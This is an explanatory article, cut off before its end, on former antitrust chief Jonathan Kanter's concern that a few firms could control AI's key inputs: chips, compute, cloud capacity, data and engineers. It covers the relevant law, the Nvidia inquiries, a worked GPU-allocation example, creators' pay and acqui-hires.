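# Jonathan Kanter on control of AI's key inputs: chips, computing power, cloud capacity, data and talent

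## Who Kanter is, the law he enforced, and what he said about AI

Jonathan Kanter is an American antitrust lawyer who led the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from 2021 to 2024. The division prosecutes cartels and monopolists and sues to block mergers that would harm competition. In speeches and interviews in 2023 and 2024, Kanter argued that a few large firms could come to dominate artificial intelligence by controlling what others need to build it: chips, computing power, cloud capacity, data and skilled engineers. He spoke of "monopoly choke points". A choke point is an input that rivals need, cannot readily replace, and must get from one or a few firms. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were still investigating the risk of monopolization in key parts of the industry in December 2026, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

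Kanter began his career at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency. According to the US Department of Justice's profile *Jonathan Kanter*, he was also a partner at two national law firms and founded a small antitrust firm. His clients included Yelp and Microsoft, both of which had accused Google of anti-competitive behaviour, as the trade site ExecutiveGov noted. The Senate confirmed him by 68 votes to 29 on 16 November 2021, and he left office in December 2024. WashU Law's page *Jonathan Kanter* now lists him as a Distinguished Teaching Professor at Washington University in St. Louis's law school and a contributor to the business channel CNBC. He also has an academic post at Carnegie Mellon University, as Marx (2025) reported in *Kanter joins faculty of Carnegie-Mellon University*.

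### The law

Most of Kanter's work rested on two statutes. The first is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements between separate firms that restrain trade, such as rivals fixing prices. Section 2 forbids monopolization, which a firm can commit on its own by gaining or keeping monopoly power through excluding rivals rather than having a better product. A Section 2 case needs two elements: the company has monopoly power, and it is using that power to exclude rivals and hold its position. Kanter described them in a May 2023 television interview, which CNBC published as *U.S. Department of Justice Antitrust Division Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Speaks* (2023).

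The second statute, the Clayton Act of 1914, covers mergers. Enforcers do not have to wait for misconduct, because the legal question is whether a deal would substantially lessen competition or lead to a monopoly. In 2024 companies had to report acquisitions worth more than about $119 million to the two agencies, which could investigate and then sue to block the deal. Kanter told CNBC that the agencies received thousands of filings a year, investigated a small fraction of them and took even fewer to court. The reporting duty has a gap that matters for AI, because a company that hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up usually has nothing to report.

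Being large is not an offence under either statute. In 2023, a CNBC host asked Kanter whether he needed to target a company so good that it has a natural monopoly. He answered that the law prohibits only anti-competitive conduct. Firms compete to win customers, so a law against winning too many would punish the behaviour it exists to encourage.

The government's case against Google over internet search shows what kind of deal Kanter objected to. Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Kanter objected to the conditions attached to the payments, under which the recipients agreed not to work with Google's rivals. He did not object to the payments themselves, since companies pay each other for all sorts of things. A federal judge ruled for the government in August 2024. In his farewell speech, published by the department as *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter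 Delivers Farewell Address*, Kanter counted the ruling as only the division's second major win under Section 2 in nearly fifty years.

The FTC also enforces the merger law, and it has its own statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 may reach further than the Sherman and Clayton Acts, at least on the broad reading the agency favoured under Lina Khan, its chair during Kanter's term. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned clients in early 2024, in *FTC Tech Summit Highlights Enforcement Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, that this reading could lead to cases over conduct the other two acts do not cover. Because the two agencies' powers overlap so much, they have to agree on which of them will investigate which company.

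### The layers of AI production

A chatbot or a coding assistant is the last step in a chain of production that people in the industry call the "stack". Its main layers are these:

- chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), the type most used to train and run large AI models, of which Nvidia is the biggest maker
- cloud capacity, which companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out from their data centres to those who do not own enough chips themselves
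- data, meaning the text, images and other material on which developers train their models
- foundation models, the large models trained on broad data on which many products are built
- applications, the products that people and businesses use

Every layer needs engineers, though they are not a layer themselves. In this debate, "compute" means the processing capacity used to train and run models, whether a developer owns the chips or rents them.

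Khan was looking at AI in this way some months before Kanter's best-known interview on the subject. In February 2024 she said the FTC was looking for chokepoints in each layer, and named chips, compute, foundation models and applications, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). Her list did not include data, which Kanter brought up repeatedly.

Some firms work in several layers of the AI industry, which complicates antitrust analysis. By 2024, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It also supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models, and to some extent competed with OpenAI by selling its own AI assistant, Copilot.

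### What Kanter said, 2023 to 2024

Kanter's public remarks on AI go back at least to 11 March 2023, when he appeared at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas. Axios' *DOJ has eyes on AI, antitrust chief tells SXSW crowd* (2023) includes a dated photograph of him on stage with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. According to *DOJ's Kanter Sets His Eyes On AI* (2023), from the news site PYMNTS, Kanter described AI as a set of tools and said the division had hired data scientists to understand them. He also mentioned Project Gretzky, named after the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who is famous for the advice to skate to where the puck is going. In his farewell address, Kanter described the project as an effort, begun at the outset of his tenure, to study emerging changes across industries, including health care platforms and pricing algorithms. This was broader than the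 AI initiative PYMNTS had presented. At SXSW he was talking about preparation and had not yet offered a theory of who might control AI or how.

One began to emerge on 27 March 2023, at an enforcers' summit in Washington hosted by the two agencies. Kanter's prepared text, *Opening Remarks at the Second Annual Spring Enforcers Summit*, mentions AI only once, in passing ("the pivot to AI"), although it does compare data to oil as the power source of new industrial tools. His more substantial point is reported in Robertson's *The US government is gearing up for an AI antitrust fight*, written for the technology site The Verge. Kanter called the current model of AI "inherently dependent on scale" and added that markets of this kind often have deep moats and high barriers to entry. Accounts of that day can easily confuse his remarks with Khan's. Khan, not Kanter, warned that AI might become "another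 site for big companies to become bigger", as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Reviewing Competition, Deception in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) confirms. She also predicted that established firms might "start to panic" and turn to anti-competitive tactics.

On CNBC on 8 May 2023, the host Andrew Ross Sorkin suggested to Kanter that the cost of chips and infrastructure would leave only a handful of AI companies. Kanter replied that markets which depend heavily on scale and data can "tip". A market tips when it moves from several rivals to one or a few firms because size itself brings an advantage. He corrected himself mid-sentence from saying that AI technologies "do have the tendency" to saying that they "may have" it. He explained how scale could concentrate the AI market, but gave no evidence that this was already happening.

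On 31 January 2024 Kanter announced that the division had "numerous" active investigations into AI. He was speaking in Brussels and named no companies, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Investigates AI Competition, Eyes Microsoft's OpenAI Deal*.

Kanter explained his reasoning at more length in his *Remarks at the Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, given at Stanford University on 30 May 2024. He argued that AI's need for huge amounts of data and computing power can give a substantial advantage to firms that are already dominant. Network effects, by which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, might then help those firms control the new markets too. He also warned that AI companies could underpay the writers and artists whose work they train on. As precedents he cited the break-ups of Standard Oil, which the government split into 34 companies, and of the telephone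 company AT&T, and the 2001 judgment against Microsoft. He said each had made room for new firms at a time of industrial change. He was also definite that AI needed no new antitrust statute, because monopolizing a market for creative works is monopolization "whether or not a large language model is involved."

The *Financial Times* interview followed about a week later, in early June 2024, and is the source of the phrase about choke points. Kanter said he was examining "monopoly choke points and the competitive landscape" of AI. The list of what this included (computing power, training data, cloud providers, engineering talent and GPUs) is the newspaper's paraphrase. *US, Antitrust*, a close retelling of the interview in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, ends the quotation before the list. Its English has clearly passed through Italian, with "the high-water mark of competition" becoming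 "the upper limit", so the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight*, is the safer source for Kanter's wording.

The three accounts quote Kanter on parts of the list, but none quotes him on cloud providers. PYMNTS reported that he called GPUs a "scarce resource", and he told the newspaper that engineers could be a raw material in the same sense as steel. He also explained why he wanted to act "with urgency" and said that investigators would be interested in corporate decisions made for their effect on competition rather than for profit.

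*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), dated 23 July 2024, removes most of the doubt about whether Kanter shared the newspaper's list. It names specialized chips, substantial compute, data at scale and technical expertise as critical ingredients for foundation models. Kanter was one of the four signatories, with Khan and the heads of competition enforcement at the European Commission and in the United Kingdom. The statement says that control of these inputs could let a small number of companies exploit "existing or emerging bottlenecks", but it describes this as a risk and does not accuse any company of doing it.

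Kanter returned to CNBC on 6 August 2024, the day after the Google ruling. The host, Jim Cramer, asked him about Nvidia, and whether the department could investigate a company simply because it had built a very large market share over twenty years with a superior product. Kanter said that market share alone does not call for an investigation, according to CNBC's transcript, also titled *U.S. Department of Justice Antitrust Division Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Speaks* (2024). He was concerned about a powerful firm using its position to crush rivals, and in particular about a monopolist that acts as a "regulator" by dictating how other companies may do business.

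In *The DOJ and Nvidia AI Market Dominance and Antitrust Concerns*, the American Action Forum, one of Kanter's critics, stated the same legal rule as he did but accused the Biden administration of largely ignoring conduct in practice and going after concentration. The charge did not fit the Google search case, which depended on the terms of Google's contracts. It was harder to judge for Nvidia, because Kanter had not publicly accused the company of any particular conduct.

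### How the two agencies divided the work

Cramer had reason to ask about Nvidia. Early in 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC disagreed over which of them would examine Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In June, around the time the *Financial Times* interview appeared, they agreed that the Justice Department would take the lead on Nvidia and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. The *New York Times* broke the story, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also ran as *US clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024). It cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, and both agencies declined to comment. The Associated Press gave the same account from two sources of its own in ABC News' *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*.

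Some years earlier, the agencies had made a similar agreement over Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Axios' *U.S. to open broad antitrust probe into AI giants* (2024) described the record of the resulting cases as spotty. Such agreements decide only who investigates, not whether anyone has broken the law. The AI agreement left Kanter with a narrower field than the one he described in public. His division was responsible for investigating the leading maker of AI chips, while Khan's agency was responsible for the best-known partnership between a cloud provider and a model developer. The FTC was also already looking into whether Microsoft had structured its deal with another start-up, Inflection AI, to avoid a merger review.

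## When control of chips, computing power and cloud capacity becomes an antitrust problem

Kanter's phrase "choke points" can cover three situations. An input may be scarce, one firm may control it, or the firm in control may use its position to shut out rivals. In AI these often occur together, but only shutting out rivals violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

### Scarcity, control and exclusion

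Nearly everyone in AI was short of computing power in 2026. In March, Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, the same month to free capacity for more profitable uses. Fortune (2026) reported in April that GPUs were scarce even inside Nvidia. The shortage looks more like the result of demand exceeding supply than of a chipmaker withholding stock from its rivals.

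A firm can also control an input without using that control against anyone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips relied on its technology. Jackson and Hogg (2025) cite the figure in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. TSMC supplies both Nvidia and Nvidia's competitors and sells no AI chips of its own, so it has little reason to withhold supply from one customer to benefit another.

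In his August 2024 interview with CNBC, Kanter objected only to exclusion. He said that market share alone did not call for an investigation, and that his cases were all about a monopolist "telling others what they can and can't do in the market" rather than changing its own product. By that standard, Nvidia would face little antitrust risk for improving CUDA, the software that developers use to program its GPUs. The risk would be much greater if it told a cloud company to stop buying from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, or lose its place in the queue.

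Other critics of Nvidia object to its control whether or not the company abuses it. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *Nvidia is building a shield of concentrated power*, argues that the lack of alternatives gives the company economic, informational and political power. Kanter's position was narrower and focused on the abuse of control, except in mergers, which he could challenge before any abuse occurred.

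Kanter said in general terms that enforcement in AI would aim for interoperability and for room for both start-ups and big companies to compete, according to Vasant and May (2024), in *US DOJ's antitrust enforcement in AI aims to ensure interoperability among business*. Three days earlier, he and the other American, European and British enforcers had named fair dealing, interoperability and choice as three principles in their joint statement. They also wrote that investments and partnerships between AI firms may be harmless, or may be a way for large firms to co-opt a competitor.

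### A test for how chipmakers share out GPUs

Kanter told the *Financial Times* in June 2024 that regulators were looking at how chipmakers decided who got scarce chips. He worried that a chipmaker might put "a thumb on the scale" because it feared helping a competitor or wanted to "prop up a customer". He also said it would matter if companies seemed to care less about profit than about "the competitive consequences".

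Accounts of the interview disagree on whether Kanter's remark about profit concerned chips or deals with start-ups. The fuller accounts place it directly after his remarks on allocation, so he was probably talking about chips, though the reasoning would apply to either. On that reading, the test is whether a chipmaker favours a buyer or restricts its supply for competitive reasons, at the expense of the chipmaker's own profit.

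In an invented example, a chipmaker has 20,000 GPUs to sell, each of which costs $9,000 to make. A large cloud company that also designs its own AI chips offers $35,000 apiece. The chipmaker instead sells to a smaller cloud company that offers $30,000 and designs no AI chips.

- Profit at the higher bid: 20,000 × ($35,000 − $9,000) = $520 million
- Profit at the bid it accepted: 20,000 × ($30,000 − $9,000) = $420 million
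- Profit forgone: $100 million

The chipmaker has given up almost a fifth of what it could have earned, and the disappointed bidder is developing a competing product. An investigator would want to know why. There are several innocent explanations:

- The smaller company has a data centre with power ready, while the larger one would leave the chips in storage for months.
- The smaller company has paid in advance or committed to buying for several years.
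- The chipmaker promised it these chips before the higher bid came in.
- The chipmaker doubts that the larger company will keep the chips, and export rules make resale risky.
- The chipmaker already depends on a handful of giant customers and wants more small ones.

The last explanation is awkward, because one reason to worry about depending on giant customers is that they are designing their own chips. An email from a sales manager could support either story, and outsiders have little evidence to judge which is right. According to Tech Policy Press, speakers at an FTC summit in early 2024 questioned how transparent Nvidia's allocation was.

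### Why lost profit is a weak guide

The idea of looking for a profit sacrifice comes from a case about ski passes. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets to include in its own pass. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing in 1985. The jury could have concluded that the company gave up short-run benefits to weaken its competitor.

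Later courts have made such cases hard to win. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists the conditions a federal court applied in the FTC's case against Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt voluntarily with the rival before, and must still sell the same product to similar customers. It must also have given up short-term profit for an anti-competitive end, and on the court's demanding reading, that end must be the "only conceivable rationale" for its conduct. The chipmaker in the example would probably win under that test. If it had never sold to the larger company before, the claim would fail at once. If it had, any of the explanations above might be enough to defeat the claim.

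Slawson applies the Facebook test to a hypothetical in which Microsoft cuts off competing AI developers from its cloud and gives the computing power to its own model, which hardly improves. Microsoft could still say that it was trying to build a better model, and that might be a sufficient defense under the test. Slawson suggests that enforcers watch for a firm that keeps using computing power on a model whose performance has levelled off, even though it could sell that power at a profit.

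A deeper problem with the test is that excluding a rival can be profitable immediately. Suppose the smaller cloud company also agrees to buy the chipmaker's networking equipment, which adds $6,000 of profit per GPU. The chipmaker now earns $540 million, $20 million more than it would have earned from the higher bid. A rival still goes without chips and another maker of networking equipment loses a sale, but an investigator would find no sacrificed profit. The test is weakest when GPUs are scarcest, because the chipmaker can turn a rival away without losing profit if other buyers are waiting to pay $35,000.

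Kanter's later teaching puts less weight on lost profit. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026), a set of slides dated 6 February 2026, quotes a 2020 appeals court ruling against the cable company Comcast on "the potential overweighting" of forgone short-term profit. A court that relies too much on lost profit could condemn a firm for an honest investment or clear one whose exclusion of rivals was profitable from the start. Under other rulings in the slides, no single framework governs monopolization, and courts must judge a course of conduct as a whole.

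One slide describes the usual method (define a market, calculate shares, put the conduct in a category) as monopolization for "unsophisticated people who don't live in the real world". Kanter would begin by asking where a company's power comes from and what makes it last. He would then ask what threatens that power, what the company has done to fend off the threats, and whether it could have achieved the same benefits another way. He would apply the elements of a legal claim only after that. An inquiry into Nvidia would have to cover CUDA, its investments and its customers' own chip projects as well as its prices. This approach gives a fuller picture than the allocation test but is much less definite, and a company could not easily tell in advance which deals were safe.

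### How concentrated chips and cloud are

Jackson and Hogg collected estimates for each part of the supply chain in late 2025:

| Input | Leading firms | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | over 80% |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, used alongside AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | over 60% together |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | over 60% together |

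These figures depend on what one counts. In an earlier letter urging the Justice Department to investigate Nvidia, Senator Warren's office put Nvidia's share at 90% of high-end AI chips and 98% of GPUs for data centres. Jackson and Hogg point out that they did not define markets as a court would. The cloud figure also includes ordinary business computing, so it is only a rough guide to who controls capacity for AI. It has changed little, though; Slawson's figures for 2023 add up to 65% for the same three companies.

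Entry is expensive. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to the Fortune article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October 2026. A newcomer also has to wait years for a data centre to be built and connected.

Jackson and Hogg write that concentration is "not inherently problematic" and that high profits may be a reward for successful research, so they do not treat either as proof of wrongdoing. They worry that a dominant firm may turn from innovating to defending its position, for instance through conditional rebates or by buying small competitors. They found that enforcement in OECD countries had so far been limited.

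The best evidence on how cloud companies use their position comes from a January 2025 FTC staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also gained rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation or exclusivity rights. Such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider and give the investor sensitive information about a developer it competes with.

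The report did not identify a rival that the partnerships had shut out. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to approve the report but objected to its fifth chapter as speculation about the future of AI, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. They said readers should skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". They had a point about the evidence, since the study was quick and covered only three deals. One of the developers, Anthropic, had also taken money and computing power from two competing cloud companies, which makes it hard to argue that either controlled it exclusively.

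A former FTC litigator took the opposite view in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, arguing that cloud companies are using their stakes in AI firms to steer the industry's development to suit their infrastructure. They could do this without cutting off any one developer, so anyone looking for excluded rivals would miss it.

### Custom chips, newer cloud firms and falling costs

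Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips. Google works with the chip company Broadcom on its processors, and AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with AI developers and cloud companies, according to 鲍's article *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In China, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the AI chip market in 2025, compared with 54% for Nvidia.

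Custom chips help some buyers more than others. Google can move work from Nvidia's GPUs to its own processors. A start-up can usually get such chips only by renting them from the company that designed them, so escaping dependence on Nvidia may make it more dependent on a cloud company. The chips also give Nvidia a motive it did not have when its largest customers were not also its competitors, as in the invented example above.

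The cloud market has new entrants too. Oracle signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda specialize in renting out computing power for AI. This is good evidence against the idea that three companies can decide who gets capacity, but weaker evidence against a choke point in chips. Nvidia, CoreWeave's main chip supplier, has also invested in the company and agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity it cannot sell, so CoreWeave is not very independent of Nvidia.

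Falling costs are probably the strongest objection to the theory. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Slawson adds that larger models may bring diminishing returns, which would give latecomers a chance to catch up. If so, control of today's chips would matter less every year. But Epoch's estimate is for reaching a fixed level of performance, and a developer competing at the frontier has to match a moving one. Judging by their spending plans, the largest companies do not expect competing at the frontier to get cheap.

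### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are a hard case for Kanter's idea. Android Authority reported in December 2026 (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*) that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking up about half of the world's memory capacity. The figures came from the market research firm IDC, which expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and phone and computer shipments to fall about 14%.

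The shortage is severe and a few firms make most of the supply, but that does not mean anyone has broken the law. A memory maker that sells to data centres because they pay more than phone companies is maximizing its profit, which is what an innocent firm would do under Kanter's test. Three suppliers could also collude, and Jackson and Hogg include a past cartel in DRAM, the standard type of memory, among their case studies. Evidence of collusion would have to come from communications between the suppliers, since a real shortage and a cartel both raise prices.

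Buyers could also exclude competitors. Slawson cites the old monopolization case against Alcoa, an aluminium producer, which the government accused of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed to deprive competitors of them. The equivalent here would be an AI company ordering memory that it did not expect to use. Slawson thought exclusion by buyers was not yet a significant risk in computing power, because most AI firms either had little buying power or were big technology companies with their own computing supplies. The shortage makes the question more pressing, but large orders are not good evidence of hoarding when the buyers are building data centres as fast as they can.

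### Where the investigations stand

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia was still open in late 2026, after a change of president. It covers the company's acquisitions, its stakes in other businesses and its sales practices, including any pressure on customers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. One line of inquiry resembles the second version of the invented example. Officials have been asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also took its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from the start-up Groq, 鲍 reported. If Nvidia did this, it may not have sacrificed any profit, so a test that looks for such a sacrifice would find no problem.

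The department is also examining Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models and data. It wants to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic route by which models reach users, and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. By 29 October 2026 the department had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for information that extends a merger review, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News. Officials have separately looked at whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (Reuters, 2026).

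The subpoenas that Nvidia received around the start of December 2026 are a separate matter. They concern the smuggling of chips to China, and prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

Nvidia also faces an antitrust investigation in France. Bologa wrote on 1 December that European regulators are examining its promises about Hugging Face, although the site's revenue of about $150 million a year would normally be too small to trigger an EU merger review. An EU court was due to rule later that month on whether the European Commission could review another of Nvidia's small acquisitions, the Israeli start-up Run:ai. In the United States, the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip companies. Arm is also moving into data-centre chips itself, so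 unlike TSMC, it could gain from treating its customers badly.

### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. Under the plan first announced in September 2025, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages while OpenAI filled new data centres with Nvidia's systems. This arrangement sounds very much like Nvidia propping up a customer.

How much the investment costs Nvidia depends on who else wants its chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on Nvidia's products at a gross margin of 70%, roughly what Nvidia earns. If nobody else would have bought those products, Nvidia gets $7 billion back as gross profit, so its shares in OpenAI effectively cost $3 billion. If other customers would have bought them, Nvidia would have made that profit anyway, and the shares cost the full $10 billion. The market of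 2026 was closer to the second case. Nvidia did not need to pay anyone to take its GPUs, so it was more likely betting on OpenAI's growth or trying to keep an important customer from moving to other chips.

Nvidia's investment would raise Kanter's concern only if it was meant to keep OpenAI from moving to another chipmaker, and the public evidence of that motive is mixed. OpenAI has signed a major supply agreement with AMD, so the investment has not tied it to one chipmaker. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, so it is less likely to be trying to pick a winner among AI developers. But stakes in both could still do harm. Jing argues in ProMarket, a competition policy site, that investments and partnerships among the largest AI companies may weaken their incentives to compete. Under Kanter's test, the terms of the investment matter more than its size, above all whether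 OpenAI gets chips ahead of other buyers or has accepted limits on what it can buy from AMD.

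## Data and engineers as inputs that large firms can control

Any number of developers can use the same data at once, unlike a GPU, so data limits competition only if someone can keep others from using it through secrecy, copyright or cost. Kanter worried that firms with many users may hold data that newcomers cannot get, and that a few AI companies may become the only buyers of human writing, art and music and underpay for it. These concerns conflict because free use of published work helps newcomers but leaves its creators unpaid.

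### The feedback loop from users to data

The developer of a product with many users can record what they ask, which answers they accept and where they give up. It uses those records to improve the product, which attracts more users and generates more records. A newcomer with an equally good model has fewer users to learn from, so its product improves more slowly. In a Brussels speech, Kanter said that platforms "grow in strength and value by inviting participation from others". At Stanford, he said that firms with power in the digital economy may have "a powerful incentive to control emerging innovations".

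The best evidence for the loop comes from search. In the Google case, the court found that Google's large volume of queries helped it improve its results. In September 2025, the court ordered Google to share some of its search and user data with qualified competitors. The loop is probably weaker for chatbots, because they get most of their general ability from text that other developers can also collect, and because the end of a conversation is harder to interpret than a click on a search result. Coding assistants may be closer to search, since users accept or reject each change.

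The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank critical of intervention in AI markets, told Japan's competition authority that such effects are unlikely to matter much in generative AI (ICLE, 2024). In similar comments to the Justice Department, ICLE recalled that people once called Google's "data monopoly" unassailable. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with far less user data than Google had. This is good evidence that user data did not keep out a strong newcomer, but weaker evidence about later entrants, who face ChatGPT's user base as well as Google's.

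Private records are harder to replace than web pages. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Andrew Ng pointed to scattered medical data and the cost of access to proprietary collections in other fields, according to *Promoting Competition in AI*, the Justice Department's summary of the event. He also thought fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying without permission, could help with such bottlenecks, but the rule would not give developers access to a hospital's files.

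Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, weakens the first worry further. It works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A newcomer can produce it without any users, but needs computing power and a good existing model. The leading developers' terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. Synthetic data therefore shifts some of the advantage from firms with data to firms with computing power. It does little to replace fresh news or private records.

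Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that labels training data, tested whether a large firm can control a data supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. According to a U.S. Senate letter of February 2026, Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and many others then stopped working with Scale because they saw it as part of a competitor. Scale suffered badly, but it was not much of a choke point because its customers could leave.

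### Kanter's argument about creators

Monopsony is market power held by a buyer, who can push down what sellers or workers are paid. At Stanford, Kanter warned that AI companies could exploit it "on levels we have never seen before". His argument runs as follows:

1. Generative AI depends on work that people have created.
2. Creators' financial incentives will come only from competition between foundation models, together with intellectual property law.
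3. Without that competition, AI companies can take the work for little or nothing.
4. Writers, journalists and artists then have less reason to produce more.

He compared this with the damage that market power on the internet had done to journalism. Michael Fricklas, the chief legal officer of the publishing group Advance, told the workshop that training AI on content without paying for it would eventually hurt AI companies too. He compared the practice to clear-cutting a forest for wood and said, "When the forest is gone, you're stuck."

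Kanter had a legal precedent for treating low pay to creators as an antitrust harm. In a 4 June 2024 interview transcribed by CNBC (2024), he described a case in which authors "would have earned less in terms of advances". He was referring to Penguin Random House's attempt to buy Simon & Schuster, though he did not name the publishers and was not talking about AI. The Justice Department sued in November 2021, shortly before Kanter took office, and a federal judge blocked the merger in October 2022. The case concerned books expected to sell well, for which publishers paid advances of at least $250,000. The two companies had about half of that market between them, and the merger would have left authors with one fewer bidder.

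The precedent establishes that harm to authors counts even if readers pay no more, but it does not fit AI training perfectly. An author usually sells a book to one publisher, so publishers have to outbid each other, whereas a newspaper can license its archive to every AI developer. The government could also act on a likely future harm because it was challenging a merger. To act against AI companies that simply decline to pay, it would need evidence of monopolization or of an agreement between them.

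### Is the cause buyer power or copyright law?

Competition between AI developers can raise what creators are paid only if the law requires developers to get a licence. Suppose a publisher's archive is worth $4 million a year to each of five developers. If copyright law lets them train on it without permission, the publisher gets nothing, however many developers there are. If they need a licence, a sole developer could offer perhaps $500,000, slightly more than the publisher would lose by licensing. With five developers, the publisher can ask for much more, because one that refuses to pay may end up with a worse product than the other four.

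The workshop evidence supports this. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said it had won detailed rules on digital replicas of actors but had less success with rules on AI training. He said almost every company was "scared to limit themselves" while courts were still deciding what fair use allowed. He also thought that letting companies train AI on people's work without paying for it favoured the biggest companies, which is the opposite of Ng's view. The panel consisted of people from the creative industries and included no AI developer who could respond to them.

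Court rulings in 2025 did not settle the matter:

- In February, a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool was not a generative model.
- In June, a judge in a case against Anthropic held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book.
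- Also in June, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The Anthropic settlement is weak evidence of what a training licence is worth, because the company was paying to settle piracy claims. The ruling in that case would have allowed it to buy a copy of each book and scan it, which would have cost far less, no matter how many other AI companies wanted the book.

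Content owners can license their work to more than one buyer. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the French developer Mistral had all signed content deals. The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft while licensing its journalism to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Universal and Warner, two of the largest record companies, had settled lawsuits against AI music start-ups and agreed licences with them. Some of these deals let a chatbot show current news rather than covering training, and large publishers have done much better than individual authors. Still, the deals are hard to reconcile with a single dominant buyer.

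Google is the best candidate for real buyer power. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued in September 2025, alleging that publishers have to let Google use their work in AI summaries if they want to appear properly in its search results. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content that December. If the allegation is right, Google gets the content cheaply because publishers depend on its search engine. That is much closer to Kanter's theory than the case of a developer relying on fair use.

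Some panelists at Stanford favoured collective licensing, in which many rights holders sell through one organization. This would help small publishers, who cannot negotiate with every developer. But it has an antitrust problem, since sellers who set prices together may be a cartel. Jonathan Taplin, an author and former producer, doubted that many AI companies would be left to sell to.

### Engineers as a raw material

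Kanter compared engineers with steel in his *Financial Times* interview and said, as Mintz quoted him, that both fit "within the traditional paradigm of what we care about". The comparison works better for engineers than for data in one way, because an engineer who joins Google is no longer available to OpenAI, though engineers, unlike steel, can resign.

His immediate concern was the acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a start-up's staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the company. Many lawyers call this a "reverse acqui-hire" and use "acqui-hire" for buying a whole company to get its staff. Kanter said that if "the form is different but the substance is the same", the department would not hesitate to act.

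Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection is the standard example. Microsoft hired two of the three founders and nearly all the staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million. According to the American Action Forum, $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors.

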